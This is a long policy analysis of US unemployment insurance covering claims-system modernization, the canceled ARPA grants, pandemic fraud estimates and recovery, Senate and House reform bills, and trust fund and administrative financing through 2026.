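New software is not enough on its own to fix late payments, as North Carolina's record shows. In September 2018, the state replaced its old claims system with a web-based one that it shares with South Carolina and Georgia. The share of payments made on time fell from 73 percent in the year to March 2018 to 52 percent in the year of the changeover. It recovered to 70 percent the next year, but the state still ranked last of the 53 programs when the pandemic began.

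The state auditor has examined the problem three times since. The first audit, in March 2022, found that the state made 1.47 million first payments late between January 2020 and March 2021, or 40 percent of the total. The second found that 43 percent were late in 2023, when there were far fewer claims. The third, published in June 2026, found that 28 percent were late from July 2024 through November 2025. Some of this improvement looks real, because the state was making about 30 percent more first payments a month than in 2023.

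In the latest audit, about 12 percent of first payments still took more than 35 days, and 6,041 people waited more than 70 days in a state that pays benefits for at most 12 weeks. The auditors estimate that late payments totaled $12.2 million, but they count only one average weekly benefit per person. Someone who waited ten weeks would normally have been owed several weeks of benefits, so the delays probably held up much more money.

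The earlier audits attributed the late payments more to management than to computers. The agency had not designed its claims process to produce timely payments, had not tracked payment times consistently, and had not prepared for the surge in claims that comes with any recession. It was also slow to carry out previous recommendations. The 2026 audit repeats these explanations without testing whether they account for the recent delays.

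In November 2023, the agency adopted a plan for handling a sudden rise in claims, but the plan has not yet been tested in a recession. The auditors want the agency to keep testing and updating it, to measure how long each stage of processing takes, and to find out which types of claims cause the most delay. The agency agreed, but said that lasting improvement also requires enough money, staff and technology.

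### How many states have replaced their systems

In June 2023, 34 of the 53 states and territories still used outdated systems for benefits, employer taxes or both, according to a count by the National Association of State Workforce Agencies that GAO cites. The number has probably fallen since. Of the eight states GAO studied, Maine and Pennsylvania had finished their projects, and Arkansas, Nevada, Tennessee and Texas planned to finish by the end of 2025. Delaware was aiming for 2026, and Ohio had no completion date for its benefits system.

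These projects are slow and expensive. Maine spent $90 million over about six years, and Pennsylvania spent $32 million over a similar period. States with work under way expected it to take two to seven years and, where they had full estimates, to cost $35 million to $85 million. Most also told GAO they were short of staff, including people with the expertise to manage these projects.

States have had mixed results from sharing the cost of new systems. Wyoming, Colorado, Arizona and North Dakota formed a group to build a shared system. In 2016 they reported that their contractor could not deliver a satisfactory working product. The group later broke up, and only Wyoming remained when it launched a system in 2019. Mississippi had more success with another group and moved its benefits and tax systems to the cloud the same year.

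New systems can need replacing or modernizing again within a few years. Nevada finished a complete replacement in 2015 and began another in 2021. Tennessee replaced its benefits system in 2016 and had started modernizing again by 2021. New systems can also make it harder to get benefits. Florida's online application created obstacles that led to a civil rights investigation, and The Century Foundation cites national data linking modernization to higher denial rates. A state that measures success only by the share of claims its computer handles could miss that benefits have become harder to get.

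Still, there is good evidence that modernization can help in a crisis. Officials in two of the eight states told GAO that newer systems let them start the pandemic programs quickly. In two states, moving call centers to the cloud helped staff manage the rise in calls, and in two others cloud hosting helped the claims system handle demand. These accounts come from the agencies, but they fit the inspector general's finding that states with modern systems started the programs sooner.

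### What became of the $2 billion

The American Rescue Plan Act gave the Labor Department $2 billion in March 2021 to prevent fraud, make benefits more accessible and speed up payment. The department created an office to oversee modernization and gave states grants. It also sent them "tiger teams" of experts in technology, operations and unemployment insurance. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2024) reviewed the teams' work.

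Congress took back $1 billion in June 2023 as part of a federal spending deal. The Labor Department canceled what remained of the grants on May 22, 2025. By then it had awarded states more than $780 million, and states had completed over 225 projects, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Labor cancels unemployment modernization grants for states* (2025). One project simplified New Jersey's application form, which had not been updated in more than a decade.

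Evermore, a former senior official in the modernization office, thinks up to $400 million of the canceled grants was unspent. Wisconsin's governor puts the canceled grants at $675 million across more than 30 states and territories (State of Wisconsin's *Gov. Evers Slams Trump Administration for Using Misleading Data* (2026)). The larger figure may be the grants' full value, including money states had already spent.

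Evermore estimates that states got to spend at least about $380 million, less than a fifth of the original $2 billion. At $35 million to $85 million each, replacing the systems of 34 states would cost between $1.2 billion and $2.9 billion. The eight states aren't a representative sample, and the largest states would probably pay more. Still, the original $2 billion was on the scale needed to replace these systems, and the states received far less than that.

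The department said the grants no longer matched its priorities and that the Biden administration had squandered money on "bureaucratic and wasteful projects." Andy Stettner, who led the modernization office under Biden, replied that the money paid for work that prevents waste and fraud. States had expected to use the grants for long-term technology upgrades through 2028.

Every state with an active grant received the same cancellation notice, according to the Department of Labor's *ARPA Grant Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Oregon lost four grants, including a $3 million grant that paid community groups to help people apply and had only about three weeks left to run (MyBasin, *U.S. Department of Labor Terminates Four Federal Unemployment Insurance Grants in Oregon*, 2025). Wisconsin lost about $29 million for work on its claims system and had not recovered it by July 2026. That spring,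 the state was still sending its legislature quarterly progress reports on the system's replacement (Blumenfeld and Pechacek, *2021 Wisconsin Act 4 Quarterly Report*, 2026).

#### Whether the grants worked

The department's inspector general, who audited $219 million in grants meant to improve access, found some support for the department's criticism. These grants made up about 28 percent of the money granted to states, according to Axios' *White House cuts aid for state unemployment systems* (2025). The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *ETA Did Not Ensure ARPA Grants Demonstrated Improvements in Access* (2025) found that, in a sample of ten states, 16 of 36 projects won funding without evidence that the problem they were meant to solve existed. Pennsylvania, for example, received $4.9 million for in-person staff and iPads but gave no data on how many people had trouble getting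 service.

States also reported results poorly. The auditors found that 114 of the 124 quarterly reports they reviewed on active projects omitted some required measures. None of the three states that had closed their grants had met all its goals. The department had also announced the grants before the tiger teams, whose advice could have helped states choose better projects.

The audit is strong evidence that the department managed the access grants poorly, but much weaker evidence for canceling everything. Missing data cannot show that a project failed, and the audit did not cover the grants for fraud prevention or for carrying out the tiger teams' advice. It also came out three months after the cancellation. The auditors recommended that the department set better standards for awarding and monitoring grants and recover $2.8 million in questioned spending.

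Some of the 2021 money is still available, and in 2026 the Department of Labor offered states grants from it for a narrower purpose, supporting identity verification. In a May release about teams the department was sending to investigate state systems, Acting Secretary Keith Sonderling said the systems face "significant financial and performance failures."

GAO put unemployment insurance on its list of high-risk federal programs in June 2022, and it remains there. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to Sonderling dated June 16, credits the department with publishing customer service standards and a plan to transform the system. But the department has not carried out all of the plan or shown that it has measured state computer systems against the standards. Without those measurements, nobody can say with much confidence which states could handle another surge.

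### AI in claims handling

States were using AI in customer service before the recent advances. Four of the eight states in GAO's 2023 study used chatbots from contractors to answer claimants' questions. Nevada launched one in July 2023 with an access grant. It was supposed to shorten waits for callers who don't speak English and reduce mistakes on claims. By September 2024 the project was complete and the money spent, but the state had published only general usage statistics and no evidence on either goal.

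Nevada went beyond chatbots in 2024, when it hired Google to build a system that would draft appeal decisions from hearing transcripts for human referees to review. Faster drafting could shorten one of the longest waits in the process. But a referee with a large backlog might approve drafts without checking them closely, and an error could cost someone months of benefits. A state could test for this by having referees decide a sample of cases without seeing the draft, then comparing the results.

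### Wyden's separate technology bills

Wyden used to put technology first in his plans for reform. In February 2021, he and three other Democrats introduced a $500 million bill to have the Labor Department develop tools for all states to share and set up a permanent digital team to maintain them. He said that reform "starts with an overhaul of technology," according to Nextgov/FCW's *Wyden bill looks to overhaul unemployment benefit tech* (2021). Bloomberg's *Democrats Want Jobless-System Overhaul After Glitches in Crisis* reported that he hoped the overhaul would lead to a single national website for claims in place of 53.

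Wyden and Bennet's first reform draft that April had two parts, the technology bill and the benefit increases, according to Melhorn (2021) of the US Chamber of Commerce. The main plan no longer includes the technology bill. The Congressional Research Service divides the 2025 bill into four parts, none of them on technology, and no section heading in the 2026 draft mentions technology.

Wyden does not appear to have explained the change publicly. One likely reason for it is that the American Rescue Plan Act provided four times as much money as his bill, weeks after he introduced it. But in July 2023, soon after Congress took back half of that money, he was considering new legislation on modernization, according to Nextgov/FCW's *States need federal standards for tech used in unemployment programs, GAO says* (2023).

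The following year, Wyden and Mike Crapo of Idaho, then the senior Republican on the Senate Finance Committee, agreed on changes to how unemployment insurance is administered. The committee's *Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity and Improved Administration Framework*, which Congress has not enacted, combines measures against fraud with new requirements for online claims and an in-person alternative. It would also have states tell employers how to help workers claim benefits.

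Keeping administration separate makes political sense because it is one of the few parts of unemployment insurance the parties have nearly agreed on. But Congress could then pass the benefit increases without the means to deliver them, and the original $2 billion would no longer cover the gap.

Two companion bills that Republicans introduced in March 2026 take a different approach to state performance. They would set a new standard for when benefits are due and let the Labor Department pause a state's administrative grants until it complies, according to the Congressional Research Service. In some cases, the department could withhold 5 percent of the money. The threat might motivate an agency that has neglected the problem, but carrying it out would leave a slow agency with less money to pay the people who process claims.

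### How the new rules would affect processing

Wyden's bill would simplify some claims. The part-time rule would spare some states a special review, and the 26-week floor would end a separate calculation. Ending the unpaid first week would also remove a rule, and claimants would receive benefits for that week. Their first payment would not necessarily arrive sooner, though, because the federal deadline would still fall about four weeks into the claim.

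Other changes would require more judgment. Examiners would have to investigate more of the reasons people give for quitting. Today, a state can reject a claim with little investigation if it doesn't accept the reason given. The ABC test could also lead to disputes over workers whose employers never reported their wages.

Even a modest rise in manual reviews could cause delays. Suppose 30 of every 100 first payments need a review, and a state makes the other 70 on time. To meet the 87 percent standard, it must also finish 17 of the 30 reviews in time. If 40 payments need a review, it must finish 27 in time, nearly 60 percent more, even though the total number of claims hasn't increased.

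The Jobseeker Allowance would probably add the most work. To apply the 2025 bill's income limit and exceptions, an agency would need facts that state wage records don't show, such as a self-employed person's income. States largely relied on applicants' word for PUA. If an agency instead checked all these facts by hand, it could create a backlog like the one in 2020.

The January 2028 deadline makes this harder, because replacing a claims system takes years. A state in the middle of a replacement might have to program the new rules into both its old system and its new one. Congress could give such states more time and pay for the extra work. It could also return to Wyden's 2021 idea and have the Labor Department build some of the software once for all states. The Jobseeker Allowance would be a good place to start, because it would be a federal benefit with largely the same rules in every state.

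## Fraud and overpayments

The rush of claims in 2020 delayed payments to eligible people and made it easier for criminals to collect benefits. In September 2023, GAO estimated that fraudulent payments during the pandemic totaled $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of all unemployment benefits paid. States have recovered very little of that money.

Wrong payments have several causes, which public debate often conflates. In identity fraud, a criminal files in someone else's name, and the victim may find out only when a tax form arrives. Other people claim under their own names but lie, for example by certifying that they are still out of work after starting a new job. Many overpayments are honest mistakes, such as when a claimant adds up a week's pay incorrectly or an examiner misreads the rules.

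The federal measure of improper payments combines all of these and also includes underpayments. The Department of Labor's *Improper Payments Historical Information* reports that much of the total is paperwork error. The causes need different remedies. An identity check can stop a thief but won't catch a real claimant who hides wages, and neither identity checks nor better wage data will correct an examiner's mistake.

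### Why PUA was easy to rob

In regular unemployment insurance, checking wage records and contacting the last employer make it hard for a thief to collect benefits. An employer asked about someone still on the payroll can report that the claim is false.

PUA usually had neither check, and the CARES Act did not require applicants to prove their self-employment or past income. A thief with a stolen name, birth date and Social Security number could apply as a house cleaner whose clients had canceled.

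Claims could also cover past weeks. In early June 2020, a claim for ten past weeks at a minimum benefit of $190, plus the $600 weekly supplement, came to $7,900. Labor Department officials told GAO that the chance to get a large amount in one payment made the programs a key target for fraud.

The thief could then file under the same name in other states. States could check for this with the Integrity Data Hub, a shared tool that compares claims across state lines, but federal law did not require them to use it. Agencies were also under great pressure to pay quickly. In one week of May 2020 they received about 3.3 million claims, more than 40 percent of them for PUA. Inexperienced new staff handled many claims. The US Secret Service said in March 2021 that international criminal groups had used stolen identities to file. Prison inmates and some government employees also took part in the fraud.

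In December 2020, about eight months after PUA started, Congress began requiring applicants to document their work or self-employment.

### Why the official figures differ

Official figures for pandemic fraud run from $4.3 billion to $135 billion, mainly because they count different things.

| Amount | Published by | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $4.3 billion | GAO, December 2022, from state reports | Overpayments that states had formally found to be fraud |
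| $45.6 billion | Labor Department inspector general, September 2022 | Payments with certain warning signs |
| Over $60 billion | GAO, December 2022 | A low estimate of the fraud rate in regular benefits, applied to all programs |
| $76 billion | Labor Department inspector general, February 2023 | Likely fraud |
| $100 billion to $135 billion | GAO, September 2023 | Likely fraud in all programs, with a separate estimate for PUA |

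The $4.3 billion figure is the most certain but the least complete, since it leaves out fraud that nobody has detected or proved. The inspector general reached the $45.6 billion figure by searching claims data for suspicious email addresses and for Social Security numbers that appeared in several states or belonged to dead people or federal prisoners. This search misses a thief who uses a living person's identity in a single state. It can also flag honest people. When Colorado's auditor flagged $73.1 million in payments, the state agency replied that it had already investigated many of the claims and cleared some.

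GAO's estimate of over $60 billion is based on weekly checks in which states draw a random sample of claims and reconstruct each one to see whether the payment was correct. From these samples, the Labor Department estimated that fraud made up 8.6 percent of regular benefits in the year to June 2021. GAO took the low end of the margin of error, 7.6 percent, and applied it to the $878 billion that all the programs had paid. That gives about $67 billion, which GAO rounded down. Using 8.6 percent would give about $76 billion, so the inspector general probably used much the same method with the higher rate.

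Both calculations assume that fraud was no more common in PUA than in regular benefits, which is unlikely. AEI's *Up to $135 Billion in Pandemic Unemployment Fraud and Still Counting* says a key reason GAO's later figure is so much higher is that GAO estimated PUA fraud separately. To produce that figure, GAO examined a sample of payments, matched it against other federal databases and modeled how claims varied with economic conditions. The Labor Department objected that the result was probably too high. GAO disagreed but conceded that nobody is ever likely to know the full amount. Its range is still the best available, because the lower figures leave out undetected fraud or treat PUA like an ordinary program.

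The House Ways and Means Committee's *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud Estimates Double* also cites outside experts who put the loss at $400 billion, which would be nearly half of all benefits. The figure came from the head of ID.me, a company that sells identity checks to states, and no official estimate comes close to it.

### How much states have recovered

From March 2020 through March 2023, states identified $55.8 billion in overpayments of all kinds and recovered $6.8 billion, according to GAO. They classified only $5.3 billion as fraud and recovered $1.2 billion of that, which is about 1 percent of what GAO estimates was lost to fraud.

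More than four-fifths of the recovered money therefore came from overpayments that states had not classified as fraud. This is unsurprising because a state can find a real claimant and deduct the debt from future benefits, but has little hope of collecting from a thief overseas who has already emptied the debit card.

In February 2026, the Labor Department's inspector general reported that financial institutions and states were still holding $912 million in unpaid benefits, about $715 million of it potentially fraudulent (Bloomberg Tax, *Labor Watchdog Finds $912 Million in Unpaid Unemployment Funds*, 2026). Recovering all of it would return less than 1 percent of the estimated loss.

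Prosecutors have pursued only a small share of the cases. By January 2023, the inspector general's investigations had led to more than 1,200 indictments or initial charges, and the office was opening over 100 new matters a week, according to GAO.

### What the response cost honest claimants

Once states realized how much they were losing, some stopped payments before investigating. California suspended more than a million claims around the start of 2021 and asked claimants to prove their identity. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office later reported that more than half of the claims were legitimate.

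A check that works well during a wave of fraud can stop mostly honest claims when fraud is rare. Suppose it catches 95 percent of fake claims and wrongly stops 5 percent of honest ones. If half of 100,000 claims are fake, it stops 47,500 fake claims and 2,500 honest ones. If only 1 percent are fake, it stops 950 fake claims and 4,950 honest ones, or about five honest claims for every fake one. The harm to honest claimants then depends on how quickly they can show that their claims are valid.

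Many states hired ID.me, whose software compares a claimant's selfie with the photo on an identity document. People who fail the comparison can show their documents to an employee on a video call, but in 2021 some waited hours to do so. The process is especially hard for people with an old phone, a poor connection or an out-of-date license. The Labor Department has since offered states a public alternative that lets claimants verify their identity online or at a post office.

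Other honest claimants received demands for money they had already spent. Michigan's agency had listed reasons for claiming PUA that federal rules did not allow, and in 2021 it told more than 600,000 people that they had to qualify again. Those who couldn't faced having to repay their benefits, although the agency had made the mistake. Someone on the state's PUA minimum of $160 a week would have received $12,920 in just the 17 weeks that included the $600 weekly supplement. Michigan later waived many of these debts.

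Michigan has recovered 50 percent of overpaid benefits since it resumed normal collections, compared with a federal target of 68 percent, according to Michigan Business Network. A recovery rate can be low because the agency isn't trying hard enough or because the people who owe the money don't have it.

States may waive overpayment debts that don't involve fraud, but Labor Department rules do not let them waive fraudulent ones. If an agency wrongly accuses a claimant of fraud, the claimant must get that finding overturned before the state can consider hardship as a reason to waive the debt.

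### Error rates since the pandemic

In 2022, GAO found that the Labor Department had no proper strategy against unemployment fraud. By September 2024 the department had ranked the main risks and matched controls to them, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented. But Congress had taken back half of the $2 billion modernization fund in 2023, which also cut money for fraud prevention. Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023) reported that GAO said this would hurt future efforts.

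In May 2026, the department asked Congress for more money to strengthen identity checks, according to FedScoop (2026). The next month, it told states to act immediately against fraud or risk losing administrative funds. It cited problems in California, Illinois and New York, all Democratic-run. The California governor's office replied that the state outperforms others on fraud, and blamed the first Trump administration for lax rules and a rushed rollout (Winnipeg Free Press' *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud* (2026)).

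The improper payment rate has fallen since the pandemic but remains well above its level just before it. The rate was 9.2 percent in fiscal 2020, 18.9 percent in 2021 and 22.2 percent in 2022, even without PUA. In fiscal 2025 it was 14.9 percent, or about $5.6 billion, according to *Improper payments rose to $183B in 2025* (Miller, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) gives 15.9 percent, probably for an earlier year, and says the program has failed to comply with federal payment rules for four straight years.

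States were making too many errors long before the pandemic. The error rate has exceeded 10 percent, the usual federal limit, in 14 of the past 18 years, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Department of Labor aims to bring it below 9.9 percent in the 2027 performance year.

Identity checks alone are unlikely to achieve that. A federal payment-accuracy page, *Employment & Training Administration*, lists the top three causes of overpayments as earnings while on benefits, job-search requirements and the reason the last job ended. A job-search error may just be a missing record from someone who was unemployed.

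A recent audit by the North Carolina Office of the State Auditor found that the state's improper payment rate averaged 22 percent, and put the cost of exceeding the 10 percent limit at about $90.3 million. The state had received a federal grant to build a system for storing job-search records, but took more than three years to make it part of claimants' weekly certification.

### The Wyden-Crapo bill of 2024

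The two parties came closest to agreement on fraud and overpayments. In July 2024, Wyden and Crapo turned their February framework into a bill, the *Unemployment Insurance Integrity and Accessibility Act*, with five more senators from each party as cosponsors (Senate Finance Committee, 2024). According to the committee's summary, the bill would toughen enforcement and protect honest claimants.

The bill would have given the government ten years instead of five to pursue pandemic fraud. States would have had to check claims against prisoner records, a national directory of new hires and a cross-matching system such as the Integrity Data Hub. The directory would help catch people who keep claiming benefits after they start work, which identity checks miss.

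The bill would have let states waive pandemic overpayments that involved no fraud when collecting them would be "contrary to equity and good conscience," and required them to do so if they had not established the debt by the end of 2025. It would also have required online claim forms to use plain language, work on phones and serve people with disabilities or limited English by the end of 2027. People who couldn't use the online system would have been allowed to file in person.

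The bill would also have given states more reason to recover stolen pandemic benefits. States gain little from doing so because the money belongs to the federal government. The bill would have let them keep up to 25 percent of what they recovered for purposes such as preventing fraud and improving their technology. They could also have kept up to 5 percent of recovered regular overpayments, but only if state law allowed waivers for hardship or agency error.

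The National Employment Law Project welcomed the framework's access standards and limits on repayment. But in *On the Bipartisan Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity and Improved Administration Framework*, it objected to the longer limitation period and to letting states keep money that would otherwise go back into the trust funds. Because the 25 percent share applied only to fraud, it would also have given agencies a financial reason to classify honest mistakes as deliberate lies.

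The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's list of unemployment bills in the current Congress, updated in July 2026, does not include a new version.

### Republican bills in 2025 and 2026

Republicans have since pursued mainly the enforcement half of the compromise. The House passed the first of its two bills on the limitation period by 295 votes to 127 in March 2025, with dozens of Democrats in favor. It passed the second by voice vote in June 2026. That bill would also set up a task force to find pandemic benefits still on prepaid cards, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would reduce federal spending by only $5 million over about a decade. Neither bill had become law by mid-July 2026.

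The five-year limit on prosecutions began to run out in March 2025 and expired for fraud in the programs' final weeks in September 2026. Under a 2003 Supreme Court decision, Congress cannot revive a criminal case once the time limit has passed, so an extension enacted now would help civil lawsuits more than prosecutions. Prosecutors already have ten years to charge mail or wire fraud that affects a financial institution.

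In March 2026, Senator James Lankford of Oklahoma and Representative Lloyd Smucker of Pennsylvania introduced the Stop Unemployment Fraud Act. It would write identity checks into law and require much of the cross-matching in the Wyden-Crapo bill, which Lankford had cosponsored. Claimants would have to submit a record of their job search every week, and states would have to verify it. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the act mentions no waivers for non-fraudulent overpayments and no standards for online access.

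By mid-July 2026, this Congress had enacted only one unemployment provision, a ban on federal benefits for people who earned $1 million or more. The Congressional Budget Office expected the ban to reduce spending by less than $500,000 over a decade.

### Whether larger benefits should wait

The section headings in the U.S. Senate draft of the 2026 bill suggest that it leaves most of this to other legislation, although individual sections could still set rules for checking claims. The Senate Finance Committee's release doesn't mention such measures either.

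That omission gives opponents a serious argument for fixing the controls first. Larger benefits increase the cost of each error and the reward for each theft. In Mississippi, a stolen claim at the maximum benefit is now worth up to $6,110 over 26 weeks. The bill would raise the maximum to about $630 a week, making the same claim worth up to about $16,380. The Jobseeker Allowance would again pay people who have no wage records or recent employer. If a million people drew $250 a week all year, the current improper payment rate would result in about $1.9 billion in improper payments.

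Supporters can reply that a permanent program, unlike PUA, could check identities and tax records from the start. If a recession comes before Congress acts, lawmakers will probably improvise again under the same pressure. Waiting for every state to meet the 10 percent limit could also delay the program indefinitely, given how often the country has missed it.

The bill might prevent some overpayments. Under its part-time earnings rule, someone with a $450 benefit who forgot to report $100 in earnings would no longer have to repay anything.

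This reply is convincing for regular benefits, which would still depend on wage records and contact with employers, but it is weaker for the Jobseeker Allowance. Congress could let the other increases take effect on schedule but start the allowance in each state only when the cross-matches and identity checks are working, with an in-person option and waivers for honest mistakes. The Labor Department would have to be ready to run the checks itself so that workers in slow states don't wait years.

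## How benefits and administration are paid for

Employers pay for nearly all of regular unemployment insurance through two payroll taxes, one state and one federal. Only Alaska, New Jersey and Pennsylvania also tax workers. State taxes go into the trust funds, and federal law lets states spend that money only on regular benefits and their half of Extended Benefits. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal FUTA tax pays for administration, loans to states whose funds run out, the other half of Extended Benefits and the public employment service.

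Benefits and administration are funded separately, so a state with billions of dollars in its trust fund can't use them to replace an old claims system or hire examiners. It depends on Congress or its own general budget to pay for those.

### Experience rating

Many states tie an employer's tax rate to its former workers' benefits. They divide the benefits charged to the employer over three years by its taxable wages over the same period, and the result largely determines the rate.

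Suppose a state taxes the first $10,000 of each worker's pay. A company with 200 workers then has a taxable payroll of $2 million a year. It lays off ten people, who draw $6,000 each in benefits, and later replaces them. The $60,000 total equals 1 percent of three years' taxable payroll, so the company's tax rate rises by one percentage point. It pays an extra $20,000 a year, which covers the full cost of the benefits in three years.

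Large layoffs weaken this link because states cap the tax rate. If the company lays off 100 people for a few months and then rehires them, their benefits come to $600,000, or 10 percent of its taxable payroll over three years. At a maximum rate of 5.4 percent, the company pays at most $324,000 over those years, and other employers cover the rest.

If the company never refills the jobs because software now does the work, its taxable payroll falls by half, and it pays at most $162,000. Experience rating therefore recovers the least when a company permanently replaces much of its workforce with software, which is the kind of layoff that worries Wyden.

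The system also tends to raise taxes soon after a recession, when employers can least afford them. Iowa's employers paid $658 million in 2011 because of the benefits their former workers drew in the previous two years, according to Iowa Workforce Development. Their contributions then declined as the fund recovered. The state's average tax rate had earlier fallen from 3.38 percent in 1984 to below 1 percent in the late 1990s.

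Legislatures often block the tax increases. Wisconsin is supposed to stop using its lowest tax schedule when its trust fund falls below $1.2 billion. The fund held only about $1 billion at the end of both 2020 and 2021, yet the lowest schedule has stayed in effect since 2018, according to WisPolitics. The legislature had suspended the increase. The fund has since recovered to more than $2.1 billion, but a state that suspends an increase before a second recession could run out of money.

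### A tax base frozen since 1983

The FUTA tax has applied to the first $7,000 of a worker's pay since 1983. Prices have more than tripled since then, so an equivalent base today would be about $23,000. In 1940, FUTA and Social Security both taxed the first $3,000. Social Security now taxes the first $184,500.

States must also tax at least the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages, and some, including California and Florida, tax no more than that. Washington State taxes more than $70,000. At the same tax rate, an employer in a $7,000 state pays as much tax on a part-time worker who earns $15,000 a year as on an engineer who earns $150,000.

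A fixed base causes trouble because benefits rise with wages. If wages and benefits both grow by 3 percent a year, benefits are about 80 percent higher after twenty years. With the same number of workers and the same tax rates, revenue from a $7,000 base doesn't grow. The state then has to keep raising its rates, hold down benefits or borrow.

California's highest state unemployment tax rate is 6.2 percent, so no employer there pays more than $434 a year per worker. A claimant who draws the maximum benefit of $450 a week for 26 weeks receives $11,700, about what an employer taxed at the highest rate pays in a year for 27 workers.

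States have kept their taxable wage bases low partly because they compete for employers. The federal credit removed the advantage of having no program, but states can still compete over how much their programs cost. A legislature that raises the base takes the blame for a tax increase right away, but the benefit doesn't come until a recession, which may be years later.

Colorado, for example, raised its taxable wage base in steps from $13,600 in 2021 to $30,600 in 2026, but it has still needed a solvency surcharge on employers since 2024.

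The Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank, recommends that states set the base at a stable share of their average wage. In a state where the average worker earns $70,000, a base of half the average wage would be $35,000. A 1 percent tax would then raise $350 per full-time worker instead of $70. The state could also cut the rate to 0.2 percent and raise about the same amount as before, but revenue would then grow with wages.

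Congress could push every state in this direction by raising the FUTA base, since states have to tax at least as much of each worker's pay as the federal government does. It could cut the FUTA rate at the same time. A tax of about 0.18 percent on the first $23,000 would still cost $42 for most full-time workers, but only $18 for someone who earned $10,000. Wyden and Bennet's 2021 financing principles, since dropped, pointed toward a change like this.

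### What the pandemic did to the trust funds

At the end of September 2019, only the US Virgin Islands owed the federal government money borrowed to pay benefits. A year later, 19 jurisdictions did, including California, New York, Texas and Illinois. The figures for 2019 to 2021 and for 2026 come from the Congressional Research Service, and those for 2025 come from the U.S. Department of Labor.

| Date | Jurisdictions with loans | Total owed |
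| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2019 | 1 | $64 million |
| September 2020 | 19 | $34.1 billion |
| September 2021 | 12 | $45.6 billion |
| September 2025 | 2 | $21.0 billion |
| June 2026 | 1 | $18.7 billion |

These sums cover only what the states had to pay. The federal government paid for the $600 supplement, PUA and the additional weeks of benefits. Without that help, state debts would have been many times larger.

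Much of the money that repaid the loans was also federal, because Congress let states use pandemic relief to repay them and refill their trust funds. Texas used about $7.2 billion this way in 2021, and Ohio about $1.5 billion. Illinois used $2.7 billion the next year. This spared employers a large tax increase, but it also gave states reason to expect a rescue next time, which weakens the case for building reserves.

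Other states used money from other sources. New York waited until 2025 and then used roughly $7 billion of state funds, which allowed its maximum benefit to increase that October.

Massachusetts sold bonds in 2022, and its employers are paying them off through a special charge. The state also discovered that it had paid for some regular benefits with federal pandemic money, and agreed in January 2025 to return $2.1 billion over ten years. Neither debt appears in the federal loan totals. The Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation's *Now is the Time* (2026) warns that the state's system still pays out more than it takes in.

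#### California's loan

If a state doesn't repay a loan within about two years, its employers start to lose part of their FUTA credit. The credit shrinks by 0.3 percentage points each year, which adds another $21 per worker to an employer's tax. After *n* years of reductions, an employer owes $42 + $21*n* for each worker who earns at least $7,000.

California's employers first paid the extra tax for 2022, so 2026 is the fifth year and they owe $147 per worker instead of $42. A restaurant with 50 employees pays an extra $5,250. The increase is not experience-rated, so an employer that has never laid anyone off pays the same extra amount per worker as one that lays people off every winter.

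A further penalty can apply to states with long-standing loans. Equifax's *Outlook for Potential Federal and State Unemployment Insurance Tax Rates in 2026* puts it at 3.8 percentage points for California, which would raise the total tax rate to 5.9 percent, or $413 per worker. The Labor Department has historically waived this penalty.

The extra FUTA tax pays down the debt slowly. The department projects that state loans will fall only to $9.6 billion by September 2031. The state also owes interest, which federal law bars it from paying with unemployment taxes. At 3 percent, interest on $18.7 billion would cost its general budget about $560 million a year.

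Two House bills, H.R. 1959 and H.R. 8892, would exempt some small businesses from the higher FUTA tax, according to the Congressional Research Service. That would be fairer to employers who had no part in California's borrowing, but the state would take even longer to repay unless someone else made up the lost revenue.

### How many states could pay for a recession

A dollar balance says little about whether a state is ready, because $2 billion is a large reserve for Iowa and a small one for Texas. The Department of Labor instead uses a measure called the average high cost multiple. It compares a state's reserves with what benefits cost in its worst recent years, both as a share of all wages paid in the state:

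- The reserve ratio is the trust fund balance divided by total wages for the year.
- The benefit cost rate is a year's benefits divided by the same year's total wages.
- The average high cost multiple is the reserve ratio divided by the average of the three highest benefit cost rates in the past twenty years.

A state with $3 billion in its fund and $250 billion in total wages has a reserve ratio of 1.2 percent. If benefits in its three costliest years averaged 1.5 percent of wages, its multiple is 1.2 divided by 1.5, or 0.8. The fund could then pay for a little under ten months of recession-level benefits without new revenue. The recommended minimum is 1, or a full year.

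At the start of 2026, 18 of the 53 jurisdictions met the minimum, down from 31 at the start of 2020. Part of the decline may be because the minimum rose in many states, where 2020 is now one of the three costliest years used to set it. The decline is still a concern, because the higher minimum reflects what a bad year actually cost.

The department expected the funds to hold a net $64.9 billion at the end of September 2026. Judging by the latest improper payment figures, regular benefits now cost about $38 billion a year, so this balance would cover less than two years of benefits even at today's low unemployment. The department projects a balance of $132.4 billion by 2031, which presumably requires several more years without a recession.

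Federal loans to states have nearly disappeared, which makes state finances look healthier than they are. Most states have no debt left from the last crisis but haven't saved enough for the next one. They can still borrow to pay claimants, so low reserves don't threaten benefits the way a failing computer system does. Workers could be hurt later if states cut weeks of benefits to rebuild their funds, as several did after the Great Recession.

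### Why administrative money falls at the wrong time

Employers pay the FUTA tax into federal accounts, and Congress decides each year how much of it states get for administration. The budget law provides a base amount for an expected number of claimants and adds money if more people claim. For well over a decade, this extra funding has been $28.6 million for each additional 100,000 people on benefits in an average week, which is $286 per person a year, or $5.50 for each week claimed. Inflation has reduced its value by about a third since 2010.

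The formula works well for costs that vary with the number of claims, such as the wages of temporary staff. It works badly for computers, security and training, which cost about the same whether a state has 20,000 claimants or 200,000. When unemployment falls, the base amount tends to fall too, and agencies let experienced examiners go. Agencies therefore tend to have less money in the years when they have time to replace and test their software. When funding rises again in a recession, their staff are busy processing claims.

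Congress has usually responded with one-time sums. It provided $500 million for administration in the 2009 stimulus law, $1 billion in March 2020 and $2 billion in 2021, which it later cut in half. A state can buy software with a one-time grant, but it can't safely hire permanent staff to maintain it. H.R. 1156, the fraud bill that the House passed in March 2025, would also take back some administrative money.

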